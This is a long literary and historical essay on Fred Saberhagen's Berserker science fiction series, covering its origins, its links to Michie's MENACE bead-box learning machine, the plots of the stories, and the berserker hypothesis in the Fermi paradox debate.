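# Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers as an early vision of hostile autonomous AI

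## Fred Saberhagen and the first Berserker story

The berserkers are automated warships in a series of science fiction stories and novels by the American writer Fred Saberhagen (1930–2007). The species that built them died out long ago, but the machines still cross the galaxy, programmed to destroy all life. Saberhagen published the first story in January 1963 and the last novel in 2005. Writers on the search for alien civilisations later named a hypothesis after them, and people who argue about AI and autonomous weapons still cite them.

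Saberhagen grew up in Chicago. He served in the US Air Force from 1951 to 1955 and worked as an electronics technician at Motorola until 1962, according to The Independent's *Fred Saberhagen* (2007), an obituary by the critic John Clute. He started writing seriously at about thirty and sold his first story to the magazine *Galaxy* in 1961. From 1967 to 1973 he was an editor at the Encyclopaedia Britannica and wrote its original entry on science fiction, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Saberhagen, Fred*. After that he made his living from fiction. The *Saberhagen Biography* on his official website credits him with more than seventy books, including a fantasy series about magic swords and a set of novels whose hero is Dracula.

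Saberhagen summed up the premise of the Berserker series in an interview with the writer Ken Rand, published as *Simply Fred Saberhagen* (1997). Two species were at war, and one built an ultimate weapon, a machine that would go through the enemy's territory and kill everything alive. When the time came to turn it off, its makers could not, or did not know how. The weapon destroyed both sides and moved on. Later stories call the makers the Builders and their enemy the Red Race.

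Saberhagen told Rand that he "eventually worked out" this background, and the first story has much less of it. In that story, the berserkers are left over from a war between "unknown interstellar empires", and their masters are long dead of unexplained causes. The masters built the machine as a random factor, which they could release in enemy territory to do what damage it could. Nobody in the story suggests that they lost control of it.

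### How the machine came into the story

*The Berserker Story* (1977), an essay in the magazine *Algol*, gives Saberhagen's fullest account of the berserkers' origin. In the early summer of 1962, he was in his Chicago apartment writing a story around what he thought was a very good idea, a working computer that played checkers and consisted of a game board, some small boxes and a stock of coloured beads. He had set the story in interstellar space without thinking about it. Well into the writing, he noticed that he had not yet named or described the menace his hero was due to destroy on the second-to-last page. He then typed a new opening paragraph about the first berserker, a vast, lifeless fortress.

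He told the same story to the interviewer Darrell Schweitzer in 1979 and to Rand in 1997. In another essay, *The Berserker Series* (1980), he added that the machine had seemed to him "not so much an invention as a recognition". These are all memories from at least fifteen years later. But Saberhagen had kept the acceptance note from Frederik Pohl, editor of the magazine *If*, and quoted it in the *Algol* essay. Pohl liked the berserker ship very much and the rest of the story less, because a wild, huge ship seemed to promise more colour and drama than a game of checkers. The note also includes the working title, "To Move and Win", which fits a story that began with a game.

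Pohl paid $50 and printed the story as "Fortress Ship", a title Saberhagen never came to like. It became "Without a Thought" in the first collection, *Berserker* (1967). Pohl also asked for more, arguing that a connected series would make a writer better known than the same number of separate stories. By 1977 Saberhagen had written eighteen stories in the series.

### A game of checkers

*Without a Thought* (1963) begins with two human ships holding a berserker at bay half a light year from the nearest sun, whose planets have defenceless colonies. The machine is almost as wide as New Jersey. People have learned that destroying one takes three ships attacking at once, and the third ship, *Gizmo*, is about eight hours away, so the crews have to stall. A Commander and his Second Officer are aboard *Foxglove*. Del Murray, a computer specialist, flies a one-man fighter with Newton, an alien animal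 that looks like a large dog with the forelegs of an ape.

The berserker has a mind weapon, a beam that takes away any human or electronic brain's power to plan or predict without the victim noticing. The machine can keep the beam on for about two hours and must then turn it off for the same length of time. In Del's drill for an attack, he switches off the ship's computers, and Newton shackles him to his chair and works the controls in a long sequence that the animal knows by rote. Newton will release Del only when he can recite a passage that ends with the last words of the Gettysburg Address and is too long for anyone under the beam to recite.

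After the first attack, the berserker proposes over the radio that Del play it at checkers, using a smaller board and fewer pieces. It says that if he plays well enough, it will not kill him right away. The Commander guesses that the game will let the berserker continuously check Del's brain while it turns up the beam and tries different settings, and that it will attack as soon as his play shows the beam is working.

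Del's first plan is a set of cards. He analyses the little game completely and draws every position that Newton could face, with an arrow for the best move. Newton is good at matching pictures, and Del needs cards only for the even-numbered moves because the berserker has said that it will always move first. Then Del realises, as the Commander does aloud on the other ship, that a player with such cards will always make the same move in the same position. A man makes mistakes, changes his strategy and, most of all, gets better as he goes along, so perfect play from the first game would give Newton away as surely as bad play.

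But Del's side loses the first four games, and its moves vary from game to game. Then it gets a draw. The Second Officer's instruments show that the beam is on and growing stronger. Losses and draws alternate for a while, then losses become rarer, and eventually every game is a draw. The Commander can only conclude that something with no functioning mind is learning to play. *Gizmo* arrives five minutes late, the berserker has to turn all its energy to the new attack, and Newton frees Del in time for him to fire his missiles.

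### The bead boxes

Del explains afterwards that although Newton could not learn the game, his toys could. The animal had hundreds of small boxes of coloured beads, and Del used about two hundred of them. On each lid he pasted a diagram of one position, with an arrow of a different colour for each possible move. Inside he put six beads of each colour. Newton had to find the box that matched the board, take out one bead without looking, make the move of that colour and leave the bead out until the game was over. If the scoreboard then showed a loss, Newton threw away the beads he had used. Otherwise, he presumably put them back in their boxes.

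Suppose that a box offers three moves and that one of them is bad. The box starts with 18 beads, so Newton picks the bad move with a chance of 6/18, or one in three. Each loss that follows from it removes one bead of its colour. If nothing else in the box changes, the odds run like this:

| Losses through the bad move | Bad beads left | All beads left | Chance of the bad move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | 33% |
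| 1 | 5 | 17 | 29% |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 14% |
| 5 | 1 | 13 | 8% |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0% |

The mathematician Matthew Scroggs, in *MENACE in fiction* (2018), praised the story for correctly explaining a machine learning algorithm. The principle is sound, but the rule has a flaw. Newton throws away every bead from a lost game, including the beads for good moves he made before the mistake. Suppose one of three opening moves always loses, and the other two are sound but still lose half the time because the later boxes are full of bad moves. In an average early game, the chance of losing a bad bead from the opening box is 1/3, and the chance of losing a good one is also 1/3 (2/3 × 1/2), so half the beads Newton throws out of that box are good. The rule never puts beads back, so after 18 lost games that began from this box, it would be empty and he would have no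 move.

The rule can still work if the losses stop early enough. But every game uses an opening box, while any one late position comes up only occasionally, so the opening boxes lose beads fastest and the late boxes, where the fatal mistakes are, improve slowest. Saberhagen made this easier for his hero. Del shows the Commander a box for the fourth move with all six orange beads gone, which means that six lost games included the same move from the same position. Saberhagen counts seven losses in the narration, though the match lasts for hours and there could have been others.

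### MENACE and hexapawn

Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, had already built a real machine of this kind from matchboxes and coloured beads. He described it, under the name MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), in 1961. It played noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, and always moved first. In a later paper, *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie reported that it had 287 boxes, one for each essentially different position in which it might have to move.

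MENACE, too, lost a bead from every box it had used in a lost game. But Michie also added one bead to each box used in a draw and three to each used in a win, so good moves could recover. He started with four beads of each colour in the box for the first move, three for the next, then two, then one. With three possible moves, a loss lowers the chance of an opening move only from 4/12 to 3/11, while in a last-stage box it removes the move at once. Michie reasoned that the later a move was made, the more responsible it probably was for the result. Del used six beads in every box, regardless of the stage of the game. When Michie simulated the learning on a computer, the program didn't become infallible in either of two trial runs against a random opponent. He thought the rewards and punishments had been too strong, causing it to settle on moves too early.

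Most people who heard of MENACE heard of it from Martin Gardner, who wrote the mathematical games column in *Scientific American*. In his March column, *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play and to win* (Gardner, 1962), he reported that MENACE was drawing consistently after 20 games and that Michie lost eight of the last ten in a tournament of 220. Gardner then offered readers a smaller project, a machine for hexapawn, which is played with three pawns a side on a three-by-three board. The machine needs only 24 boxes, with a single bead for each move. After a loss, the owner removes only the bead for the machine's last move. If the machine later comes to an empty box, it resigns, and the owner removes the bead for the move before. An early move is removed only when every continuation from some later position has failed, so good moves are never removed. In Gardner's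 sample tournament, the machine played perfectly after 36 games, of which it had lost 11.

Saberhagen's story has a good deal in common with this column, which came out a few months before he started writing:

- Gardner suggested checkers on a reduced board as another game for a matchbox machine, and said that even the smallest chess was far beyond one. Del is glad that the berserker did not want to play chess, because he could never have rigged that up.
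- The hexapawn machine always moves second, like Newton, and its owner draws the beads with closed eyes.
- Gardner remarked that a computer with a randomiser driven by radioactive decay would be unpredictable even in principle. In the story, people believe that the berserker chooses its tactics in just this way.

The draws also fit, since four-by-four checkers is a draw with best play on both sides. Gardner gave this solution in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* (Gardner, 1969), the book version of the column.

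Saberhagen named neither man in his 1977, 1979, 1980 and 1997 accounts of the story's origin. The closest he came to an acknowledgement is in the story itself, where Del admits that the basic idea is "a couple of centuries old". Gardner mentioned another science fiction story in his book, but not this one. Saberhagen had very likely read the column, but this is an inference from how closely the story matches it.

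Learning machines were already in the news. Arthur Samuel of IBM had reported, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The point of Saberhagen's story is that the boxes learn without a computer. The berserker reasons that a player who improves must have a working mind, but the boxes improve without any of the faculties that the beam takes away. They do not plan or predict; only the number of beads in them changes. Del drew the diagrams and set the rule beforehand, but he put no preference for good moves into the boxes. That preference came from the games, while he sat shackled and unable to think. The Commander's test would catch a fixed table of moves, but not one that changes with the results.

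Peter Sandiford, a reader of Gardner's who directed operations research at Trans-Canada Air Lines, played much the same trick on two high school students. He put them in separate rooms and let them believe they were playing hexapawn against each other, when each was playing a set of bead boxes. Gardner's book includes their running comments. One said of the opponent, "She's getting wise to my action now." Another comment was that he was not really thinking. When Sandiford showed them the boxes, they could hardly believe they had not been playing a person. The prank was informal and the game trivial, but the boxes' improvement alone was enough for both students to take them for a person.

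### Earlier killing machines

Saberhagen did not claim to be the first to write about war machines that no one can turn off. He wrote in 1977 that the idea was original with him only in the sense that he knew of no other use when he came up with it, and he named Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948) as an earlier one. The spaceship in Sturgeon's story closely resembles a berserker. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* describes it as a relic of a long-past interstellar war, programmed to wipe out organic life.

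Other writers had come close in the 1950s. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), self-replicating killer robots built for a war between the superpowers design new models that pass for human. In his "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories set up during a war keep producing afterwards, using up resources the survivors need, and nobody can persuade them to stop. Walter M. Miller Jr.'s "I Made You" (1954) is about a damaged war machine on the Moon that kills anyone who comes within range, including a man who helped to program it. Eight months before "Fortress Ship", *If* had also printed Leiber's "The 64-Square Madhouse" (1962), about a chess computer that learns. In Dick's and Miller's stories, the people who made the machines are still present. Saberhagen, like Sturgeon, removed the makers, leaving nobody to hold responsible or to ask how to turn the machines off.

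### What Saberhagen said the machines mean

In *Speaking with Fred Saberhagen* (1979), Schweitzer asked whether the berserkers were an expression of runaway technology and whether Saberhagen feared machines getting away from us. Saberhagen did not think so. He said that the berserkers did not really represent technology, but that being technological perhaps made them seem more real than living beings or demons would. He added that with four billion people on the planet, we need a lot of technology to survive. Schweitzer then asked whether he had had modern demons in mind, and Saberhagen agreed that "demons might be closer to the idea". Schweitzer suggested the word, but it fits what Saberhagen had written two years before, when he listed his robot killers with demons and vampires among the unlikely monsters that he did best.

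In 1997 Saberhagen sounded different, telling Rand, "Off and on, I'm a technophobe." His examples were a modem that stopped working whenever he checked his e-mail and a little fire-fighting robot that had wet his shoes at a convention, so the remark is weak evidence that he seriously feared technology. He reminded Rand that he had once made his living as an electronics technician. He also said that he did not set out to teach moral lessons. His characters face moral questions, but his aim was to keep readers turning the page.

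Reviewers still found lessons in the books. Encyclopedia.com's *Saberhagen, Fred 1930–* quotes a *Publishers Weekly* reviewer who called them "violent cautionary tales". It also quotes Tom Easton of *Analog*, who traced their appeal to our mixed feelings about machines that support us and also take our jobs. Both reviewers were judging the effect of the series, and an author can write a cautionary tale without intending to. But nothing Saberhagen said in these essays and interviews suggests that he meant the first berserker as a warning about intelligent machines.

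The series can also easily be read as a Cold War parable of the doomsday machine, the imagined weapon that would kill everyone, including its owners, once a war set it off. The main support for this reading is Clute's obituary of Saberhagen. Clute wrote that the idea was beautifully designed to resonate with the paranoias of the Cold War, and saw in it an "out-sourcing" of fear and guilt about nuclear war. He was writing more than forty years later, as a critic explaining why the stories worked on their readers.

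Some circumstantial evidence about Saberhagen also supports reading the story as a Cold War parable. He had served in the Air Force during the Korean War. If he did read Gardner's column, he also read there that the mathematician Norbert Wiener feared governments would hand decisions to game-playing machines, which might push everyone into a suicidal war. And in a fantasy trilogy that he began in 1968, he turned a nuclear fireball into a demon, as SF Encyclopedia notes. But he did not mention the Cold War in any of his four accounts of how the berserkers began. In 1962 he also had not yet worked out the part of the premise that best fits the parable, that the weapon destroys its own makers along with their enemy.

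## How the machines think and how people beat them

Every berserker has the same fixed command, to destroy all life, but it chooses its own methods and learns from experience. The machine in Saberhagen's first story has picked up the language of Earth's spacemen, and centuries of fighting may have taught it to be wary. A thousand years earlier it would have swept the human ships aside, but it can tell that accumulated damage has weakened it, so it waits and negotiates. Its voice cracks like an adolescent's because it builds words from recorded syllables spoken by male and female prisoners of different ages. The Commander sees no reason to think it kept the prisoners alive once it could talk.

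Saberhagen was inconsistent about whether the machines are conscious. In the first story he calls the berserker's war on life "unconscious", but he also writes that it is "in some electrical way conscious" of its own weakening. Forty years later, a Kirkus review of the novel *Berserker's Star* (2003) described the machines as self-aware and more intelligent than people. The plots work either way, since they need only a machine whose plans all serve the same end.

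In Saberhagen's *Some Events At the Templar Radiant* (1979), the physicist Georgicus Sabel wires together the surviving pieces of a berserker's brain on a laboratory bench, well away from anything he recognises as a weapon, and questions it. He works in a fortress that berserkers once held for several hundred years. He studies the Radiant, a point of light at the fortress's centre, and wants any observations of it that remain in the machine's memory. The berserker tells him that life is to be destroyed and offers to trade some kinds of information for lives. Sabel fetches a laboratory animal, but the machine refuses it because it is not a human life, although its command covers animals too. A berserker can therefore pass up a small killing to try for a more valuable one.

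Sabel's real reason for keeping the machine talking is to let his instruments record how its brain works. He cannot read its memory directly, because the Builders protected it with trapdoor functions, calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to undo without a secret. Undoing them would take the largest human computer longer than the universe will last. But he reasons that the Builders must sometimes have wanted to approach their own machines safely, at least for testing, so there should be a way to disable the purpose of killing and leave the memory and intelligence intact. He sets his computers to look for it.

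### Random tactics

People in the first story believe that a berserker draws its tactics from radioactive decay, which would give it a real advantage. Suppose a ship can flee by either of two equally good routes and a berserker can block only one. If the machine favors one route, crews will learn this and take the other. If it picks at random with equal chances, it will catch half of them whatever they do. A program that imitates randomness would be less safe, because anyone who captured one machine and copied the program could work out the next choice, whereas no one can predict when an atom will decay.

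Randomness is useful only when the opponent could otherwise prepare, so a machine that can win at once should do so. The berserker uses its mind weapon on Del but fails to attack while he is helpless, when it would certainly have succeeded. Saberhagen suggests that either Newton's flying deceived it or it was avoiding predictability "at almost any cost". He calls the machine "half genius, half idiot". If the second explanation is right, the Builders made a serious design error, and Del is alive because of it. The error is also convenient for a writer, who can have such an enemy spare the hero at any moment without making it act out of character.

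### Goodlife

A berserker will keep a person alive for a while if that person can help it kill others. The second story, "Goodlife" (December 1963), is about a man whom a berserker has held prisoner since early childhood. According to *Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers*, an online history of the magazine stories, the machine has taught him to hate human beings. When it captures a man and a woman, he is drawn to them, while a character called Hemphill has to work out how to blow the machine up.

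The berserker has controlled everything its prisoner knows about people, but he had never met any as an adult. It mistakenly treats his upbringing as if it were a program. The error is believable in a machine whose own purpose never changes, and it doesn't depend on the humans being lucky. Hemphill reappears fifteen months later in "Stone Place", scouting for the human fleet.

Greenleaf, the collaborator in *Wings Out of Shadow* (1974), chose his side as an adult. He expects the berserkers to kill him, and he wants his death to be quick, easy and not too soon. He argues that governments, parties and corporations use people up and drop them, while the machines kill a good servant cleanly. "All they want is for us to die, not suffer," he says. This is a fair reading of the basic command, which does not call for cruelty. But the machines will use pain as a tool, and the one in charge of Greenleaf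 warns him that failure "will bring unpleasant stimuli".

The machine keeps Greenleaf because it needs him to get captured fighters ready for use. Berserkers are chasing the *Hope*, a huge ship full of evacuees, and have already boarded the carrier that protected her. They have taken heavy losses, so they want to send the carrier's nine small fighters ahead of them against the *Hope*'s automatic defences. The fighters have no fully automatic mode, so each needs a mind, or some substitute for one, connected on board. Greenleaf has a few hours to arrange this, and he needs help from Ian Malori, a captured historian who understands the equipment and has every reason to sabotage it. The machine leaves the two alone together because Greenleaf assures it that he can easily dominate an injured man. The situation Saberhagen set up weakens the machine by making it depend on people it means to kill.

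Human law in the series punishes serving the berserkers with death. Sabel knows that the working berserker parts in his laboratory would count as evidence of goodlife activity, even though he doesn't intend to help the machines. In *Berserker's Planet* (1975), people go further than Greenleaf and serve out of belief, in a cult that worships Death as the only good.

"The Peacemaker" (1964) is about an attempt to appease a berserker. In the 1967 collection, a member of an alien species called the Carmpan narrates short passages between the stories. In the passage between "The Peacemaker" and "Stone Place", the narrator begins by saying that for most men the war "brought no miracles of healing", and so evidently regards whatever good came of the attempt as an exception.

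### The battle at the Stone Place

The early stories mostly set a few people against one machine, but *Stone Place* (1965) is about the war itself. Its hero is Johann Karlsen, the young High Commander of the solar system's defence. His half-brother, Felipe Nogara, heads the interstellar empire of Esteel. Karlsen became ruler of the planet Austeel through Nogara, but he holds the position by his own ability. The viewpoint character is Mitchell Spain, a writer from Mars who enlisted for the pay.

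Karlsen has two lines of more than a hundred ships each. Hemphill reports about two hundred berserkers behind a dark nebula, the Stone Place, and thinks they have not noticed the human fleet. But about three hundred appear, already attacking and spreading out to surround the fleet. They seem to have underestimated the human numbers too, because they have to stop and regroup.

Karlsen drives straight at the centre of the berserker fleet. Six heavy ships behind him fire C-plus cannon, whose massive slugs have their own faster-than-light engines. The slugs skip in and out of normal space, so they can pass through the human formation and become solid near the target. Soon the battle moves too fast for anyone to follow, and both sides leave the fighting to their computers. These machines are alike except for their orders, and Saberhagen describes them as "faithful slave of life against outlaw,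 neither caring, neither knowing".

After this exchange the human ships ram the berserkers and send marines inside them. Karlsen's flagship gets stuck halfway into an enemy hull, and Spain loses a hand to one of the robots defending it. By then Karlsen can no longer direct his fleet, because the destruction all around makes communication impossible. This hurts the berserkers more, because they had been linking their computers into a single brain and now each has to fight alone.

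Afterwards, someone near Spain dictates the first count:

| | Human fleet | Berserkers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | more than 200 ships | about 300 machines |
| Lost or destroyed | 15 ships, about 8,000 men | 90 machines |
| Captured or wrecking themselves | none reported | 176 machines |
| Escaped | – | 30 or more |

The victors also free about twelve thousand prisoners. By these figures, the berserkers lose almost nine-tenths of their fleet and the humans less than a tenth of theirs, although nearly every human ship seems to be damaged.

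The speaker credits the victory to newer and stronger hulls, better long-range weapons, unexpected tactics and good marines, though he allows that religious people will explain it differently. He also praises Karlsen for attacking when the fleet was united. The Venerians, from a colonised Venus, had quarrelled with Karlsen's side, and Karlsen had just asked their forgiveness and thrown away a set of papers about them.

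Most of these explanations rest on real limits of the machines. The berserkers are old, and as the flagship closes in, Spain reflects that each of them has a rotten spot somewhere under its skin because the life of the galaxy has been fighting them for fifty thousand years. The losses are harder to believe, since Karlsen deliberately charges into an encirclement by a larger fleet and loses only 15 ships. Saberhagen also prepares readers for Karlsen's victory by having a Carmpan prophet foresee it near the beginning. People in the story reckon that the Carmpan are right nine times out of ten.

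### When the machines began to multiply

The first story shows many berserkers but no factories, so someone reading only that story would assume that the supply was limited. The closing scene of "Stone Place" also fits a limited supply. The victors expect to keep hunting the surviving machines for a long time and hope the captured ones will give them a lead on where berserkers come from, but no one mentions replacements.

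By 1977 this had changed. In his essay in *Algol*, Saberhagen wrote that the series had established secret automated bases where the berserkers repair and improve themselves and build new berserkers. He did not say which story introduced the bases, but it must have appeared between 1963 and 1977, and probably after "Stone Place", because they would have undermined the victory in that story.

The essay also explains how bases that build berserkers served the series. When Pohl read "Stone Place", he worried that Saberhagen meant to wipe out the berserkers and end the series. Saberhagen wrote that he was "already too smart for that", and that the machines came back from near-extinction as briskly as dandelions. He compared this sort of series to a succession of football seasons, in which the victories and disasters of one chapter mean nothing when the next begins. He needed his heroes to win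 without the enemy ever running out, and the bases made that possible.

Berserkers that can repair themselves and build better models no longer have to fight in old, damaged hulls, the weakness that had decided the early battles. In its review of *Berserker: Blue Death* (1985), *Publishers Weekly* describes berserkers as programmed to rebuild and redesign themselves, so that they present "ever-greater challenges". People could therefore no longer count on having the newer ships.

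### The longer books

In the novels, Saberhagen tried other kinds of attack and other relations between people and machines. *Brother Assassin* (1969) grew out of magazine stories from 1967 in which the berserkers attack humanity's past. Steve (2023) summarizes one of them, "Stone Man", in *SF Diary Review*. On one planet in the universe, time can be physically controlled, and the machines go back to attack the first colonists so that the millions of people descended from them will never be born.

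In *Berserker Man* (1979), people believe the war is over until the machines come back stronger than before. Humanity's best hope is a half-human, half-machine child who may also turn out to be its destroyer. In *Blue Death*, Niles Domingo hunts the berserker that cost him his family and his left leg. He succeeds, but according to *Publishers Weekly* his fanaticism turns him into an "inhuman acolyte" of the machine.

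*The Berserker Throne* (1985) returns to Sabel's idea of a safe way to control a berserker. An exiled prince, in danger after the assassination of an empress, finds a disabled berserker and thinks he has cracked its control code. Here the human misjudges the machine, because he needs to escape and badly wants it to be controllable.

In the later novels, the berserkers' behaviour is harder to explain by their basic command. In *Berserker Kill* (1993), according to *Publishers Weekly*, a berserker steals a research station holding a billion human zygotes meant for a colony and takes it into a nebula. One would expect it to destroy the zygotes immediately, and the people it robs are baffled. The title machine of *Shiva in Steel* (1998) wipes out entire colonies with the help of subordinate machines. By *Berserker's Star*, the berserkers can imitate people with androids, a much more advanced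 imitation than the stitched-together voice of 1963. The last novel, *Rogue Berserker*, came out in 2005.

### Does human inconsistency beat machine logic?

In the first story, the berserker acts at random and may lose an otherwise certain victory by doing so. Del survives because Newton exactly follows a set of rules he does not understand, and even the variety in Newton's moves comes from those rules. The story is therefore poor evidence for the common reading of the series, that humans win because they are inconsistent while the machines are limited by logic.

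"Wings Out of Shadow" supports the idea much better. Both sides use computers to steer in combat, and the berserkers add randomising devices, because an opponent could anticipate a ship that always chose the manoeuvre most likely to work. The humans outdo even the best randomiser by suppressing the pilot's conscious mind, which is far too slow, and connecting the subconscious to the ship. The pilot experiences the fight as a nightmare. Malori sees the berserker as a demonic priest in a pulpit and attacks it with a meat cleaver, which is really the ship's laser.

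This human advantage works only for some people, and not for long. Pilots come back catatonic or hysterical and can never fight this way again. Malori returns convinced that he fought well, but the gun-camera recordings show him sparring with the enemy as if he did not want to hurt it, and two other pilots had to break off their own attacks to rescue him. The advantage also depends on an invented theory that some brain processes take place outside time, which appalls most physicists in the story. It gives people an ability that no berserker can build, and Saberhagen offers no reason for it except that it works. Of all the human advantages in these stories, this one owes the most to his need to give people a way to win.

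Moreover, the commander in the story is already trying to replace the pilots with machines because human minds have failed. Malori has brought several hundred personae, artificial models of historical figures that he uses in research, many of them soldiers. They have no subconscious, but he expects them to be better randomisers than any other device available.

More of the stories fit the moral that the blog Skulls in the Stars found in the first collection, that human bravery, ingenuity, compassion and selflessness are a match for the machines. Saberhagen encouraged this reading. The Carmpan narrator introduces "Berserker's Prey" (1967), about captives held like well-kept cattle in a captured transport, by remarking that even tenderness may sometimes be one of life's weapons, as quoted in *The Later Tales*. In "Goodlife", the berserker fails to allow for its prisoner's feeling for other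 people. Compassion counts for less at the Stone Place, where Karlsen's apology unites his fleet, but the fleet also has new hulls and a cannon that can shoot through its own side.

### Machines on the side of life

Humans in the series win without giving up intelligent machines. Their computers aim their missiles and fight most of the battle at the Stone Place. Saberhagen wrote at the start of "Wings Out of Shadow" that powerful machines can pass on good, just as living things can pass on evil.

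While writing the Berserker stories, Saberhagen also wrote about a benevolent AI, Ardneh, in the trilogy later collected as *Empire of the East* (1979). The books take place on a ruined Earth where people have forgotten technology and use magic, and where, according to SF Encyclopedia, a vision of science slowly revives. The third book, *Changeling Earth* (1973), was reissued in 1988 as *Ardneh's World*.

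*Octagon* (1981) is weaker evidence because its computer runs a war game, and so is neither a friend nor an enemy of life. The game is Starweb, a real play-by-mail game that Rick Loomis started in 1976, in which players could choose to be berserkers. Saberhagen had let Loomis use the name in return for permission to put a fictional Starweb in his novel.

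## The berserker hypothesis in the Fermi paradox debate

Saberhagen let the berserkers replicate so that his series would not run out of enemies. In the 1970s and early 1980s, scientists were seriously asking what self-replicating machines would do to a galaxy. Some suggested that machines like the berserkers might be why nobody has found aliens.

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, so one would expect other civilisations to have arisen long before ours and at least a few to have spread between the stars. But nobody has found an alien signal, spacecraft or ruin. In 1975 Michael Hart put the absence of visitors on Earth at the centre of the problem and called that absence "Fact A".

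The idea of a self-copying machine comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work on it was published in 1966, after his death. A machine that builds a copy of itself from a description seems to need a description that includes the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use the description twice, first following it as instructions to build a new machine, then copying it without interpreting it and giving the copy to the new machine. In 1980 Robert Freitas applied the idea to spacecraft and estimated the size and composition of a probe that could mine a moon or asteroid and build more probes there.

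### The argument that nobody else exists

A civilisation with such a probe has to build only the first one. If the number doubles in each generation, one probe becomes more than a hundred billion in 37 generations, so the main limit is travel time. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) estimates that probes as slow as the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star in the galaxy within 2 billion years, and probes close to the speed of light in 150,000. In *Xenology*, a popular article from 1983, the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin cites a calculation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos that slow colony ships could fill the galaxy in 60 million years, including pauses for each colony to build up its industry. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so even the slowest probes would have had time to reach it.

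In a 1980 paper, "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist", the physicist Frank Tipler argued that no civilisation able to travel between the stars has ever existed in the galaxy. He reasoned that such a civilisation could build a self-replicating probe, and that one probe would be enough to fill the galaxy with copies. Since there are none here, he concluded that nobody has ever built one, and therefore that no such civilisation has existed. This last step is weak because a civilisation might be able to build a probe and choose not to.

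Carl Sagan and William Newman attacked this step in 1983. They argued that copying errors could build up over generations, with unintended consequences, so a prudent civilisation would not build such machines. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the engineer Alex Ellery (2025) reports their worry that unchecked probes would consume the galaxy within 150 generations, and then each other. If the number of probes doubled each generation, one probe would become about 10⁴⁵ in that time. Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down other civilisations' probes.

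Prudence works as an explanation only if every species is prudent. Brin used the term non-exclusiveness for the opposite assumption, that alien species will not all behave alike unless something forces them to. The astronomer Duncan Forgan (2019) strengthened the objection in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, arguing that once the technology is good enough, a few individuals in a single civilisation could break a ban and launch a fleet.

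### Deadly probes

In *The Great Silence*, a 1983 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*, Brin surveyed the proposed explanations and judged them by whether they fitted the observations and whether they needed all aliens to act the same way. Science Frontiers quotes his conclusion that only two were "wholly consistent with observation and with non-exclusivity". In one, "Ecological Holocaust", waves of settlers ruin the planets they occupy and leave them unable to produce intelligent species for a long time. The other, "Deadly Probes", meets the second criterion because it needs only one civilisation to release the machines, whereas Sagan and Newman's explanation needs every civilisation to refrain.

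In *Xenology*, his version of the survey for the magazine *Analog*, Brin writes that "Saberhagen's 'Berserkers'" might make life rare if some civilisation released them by accident. He credits the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford with a variant in which a paranoid species deliberately sends out probes that fill the galaxy, wait for new radio traffic and home in on it with powerful bombs. Brin adds that we can no longer call back broadcasts such as *I Love Lucy*.

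The hypothesis has no single author. It grew out of fiction and the replies to Tipler, and it covers both accidents and deliberate attacks. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Milan Ćirković (2009) describes it as a particularly disturbing version of Tipler's argument, in which the probes are weapons that somebody made intentionally or by mistake. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) drops the weapons and proposes that the first species to spread through the galaxy destroys the others without noticing, as a construction crew destroys an anthill.

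Killer probes would explain why there is nobody to hear from, but not why we see no probes, which was Tipler's original evidence. Supporters of the hypothesis also have to assume that the machines hide, destroy themselves after their work, or have not come here yet.

### Why is there still life on Earth?

Earth has carried life for over three billion years, about fifty times as long as Jones's settlers would need to fill the galaxy. A machine under Saberhagen's standing order would attack a living planet even if it had no radio or animals. If a fleet of self-replicating berserkers had set out from anywhere in the galaxy a billion years ago, it should have sterilised Earth while the most advanced life here was still very simple. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued similarly in 2013 that even slowly replicating killer probes, if they could destroy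 civilisations elsewhere, would very probably have reached us too.

One reply is that only the inhabitants of a surviving planet can ask the question. If berserkers had killed almost everything, the few remaining observers would all live on planets the machines had missed, and they would hear nothing from the rest. This argument is logically sound, but it requires that machines that multiply exponentially overlooked a planet with obvious life for billions of years.

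Benford's variant avoids the problem by having the probes ignore life until it produces technology. These are no longer Saberhagen's machines, and they also make the hypothesis easier to check. Suppose that a probe waits at another star, hears a broadcast from Earth and sets off at once. The delay is the time the signal takes to get there plus the time the probe takes to come back:

| Distance of the probe | At a tenth of light speed | At half light speed | Close to light speed |
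|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years (the nearest star) | 46 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| 10 light years | 110 years | 30 years | 20 years |
| 25 light years | 275 years | 75 years | 50 years |
| 50 light years | 550 years | 150 years | 100 years |

*I Love Lucy* first went on the air in 1951, 75 years ago. If probes could detect the programme, those travelling at nearly the speed of light have had time to reach us from up to about 37 light years away, and those travelling at a tenth of that speed from up to about 7. But a fleet that had filled the galaxy should have a probe at every star, including ours, and that probe would have detected the broadcast within hours. Any such machines must therefore be sparse, slow or poor at detecting signals, or they must attack only after detecting something more threatening than television. Each of these assumptions gives a young civilisation more time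 to escape.

### Running and hiding

In *low profile*, a mailing-list post, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) worked through the choices of a civilisation in this position. Its early radio signals are already spreading at the speed of light, and it does not know whether anyone is listening. Some of its members will want to leave as fast as possible. They should travel far, send no recognisable signals home and change direction somewhere along the way, because the ionised gas along their path could lead a pursuer to them.

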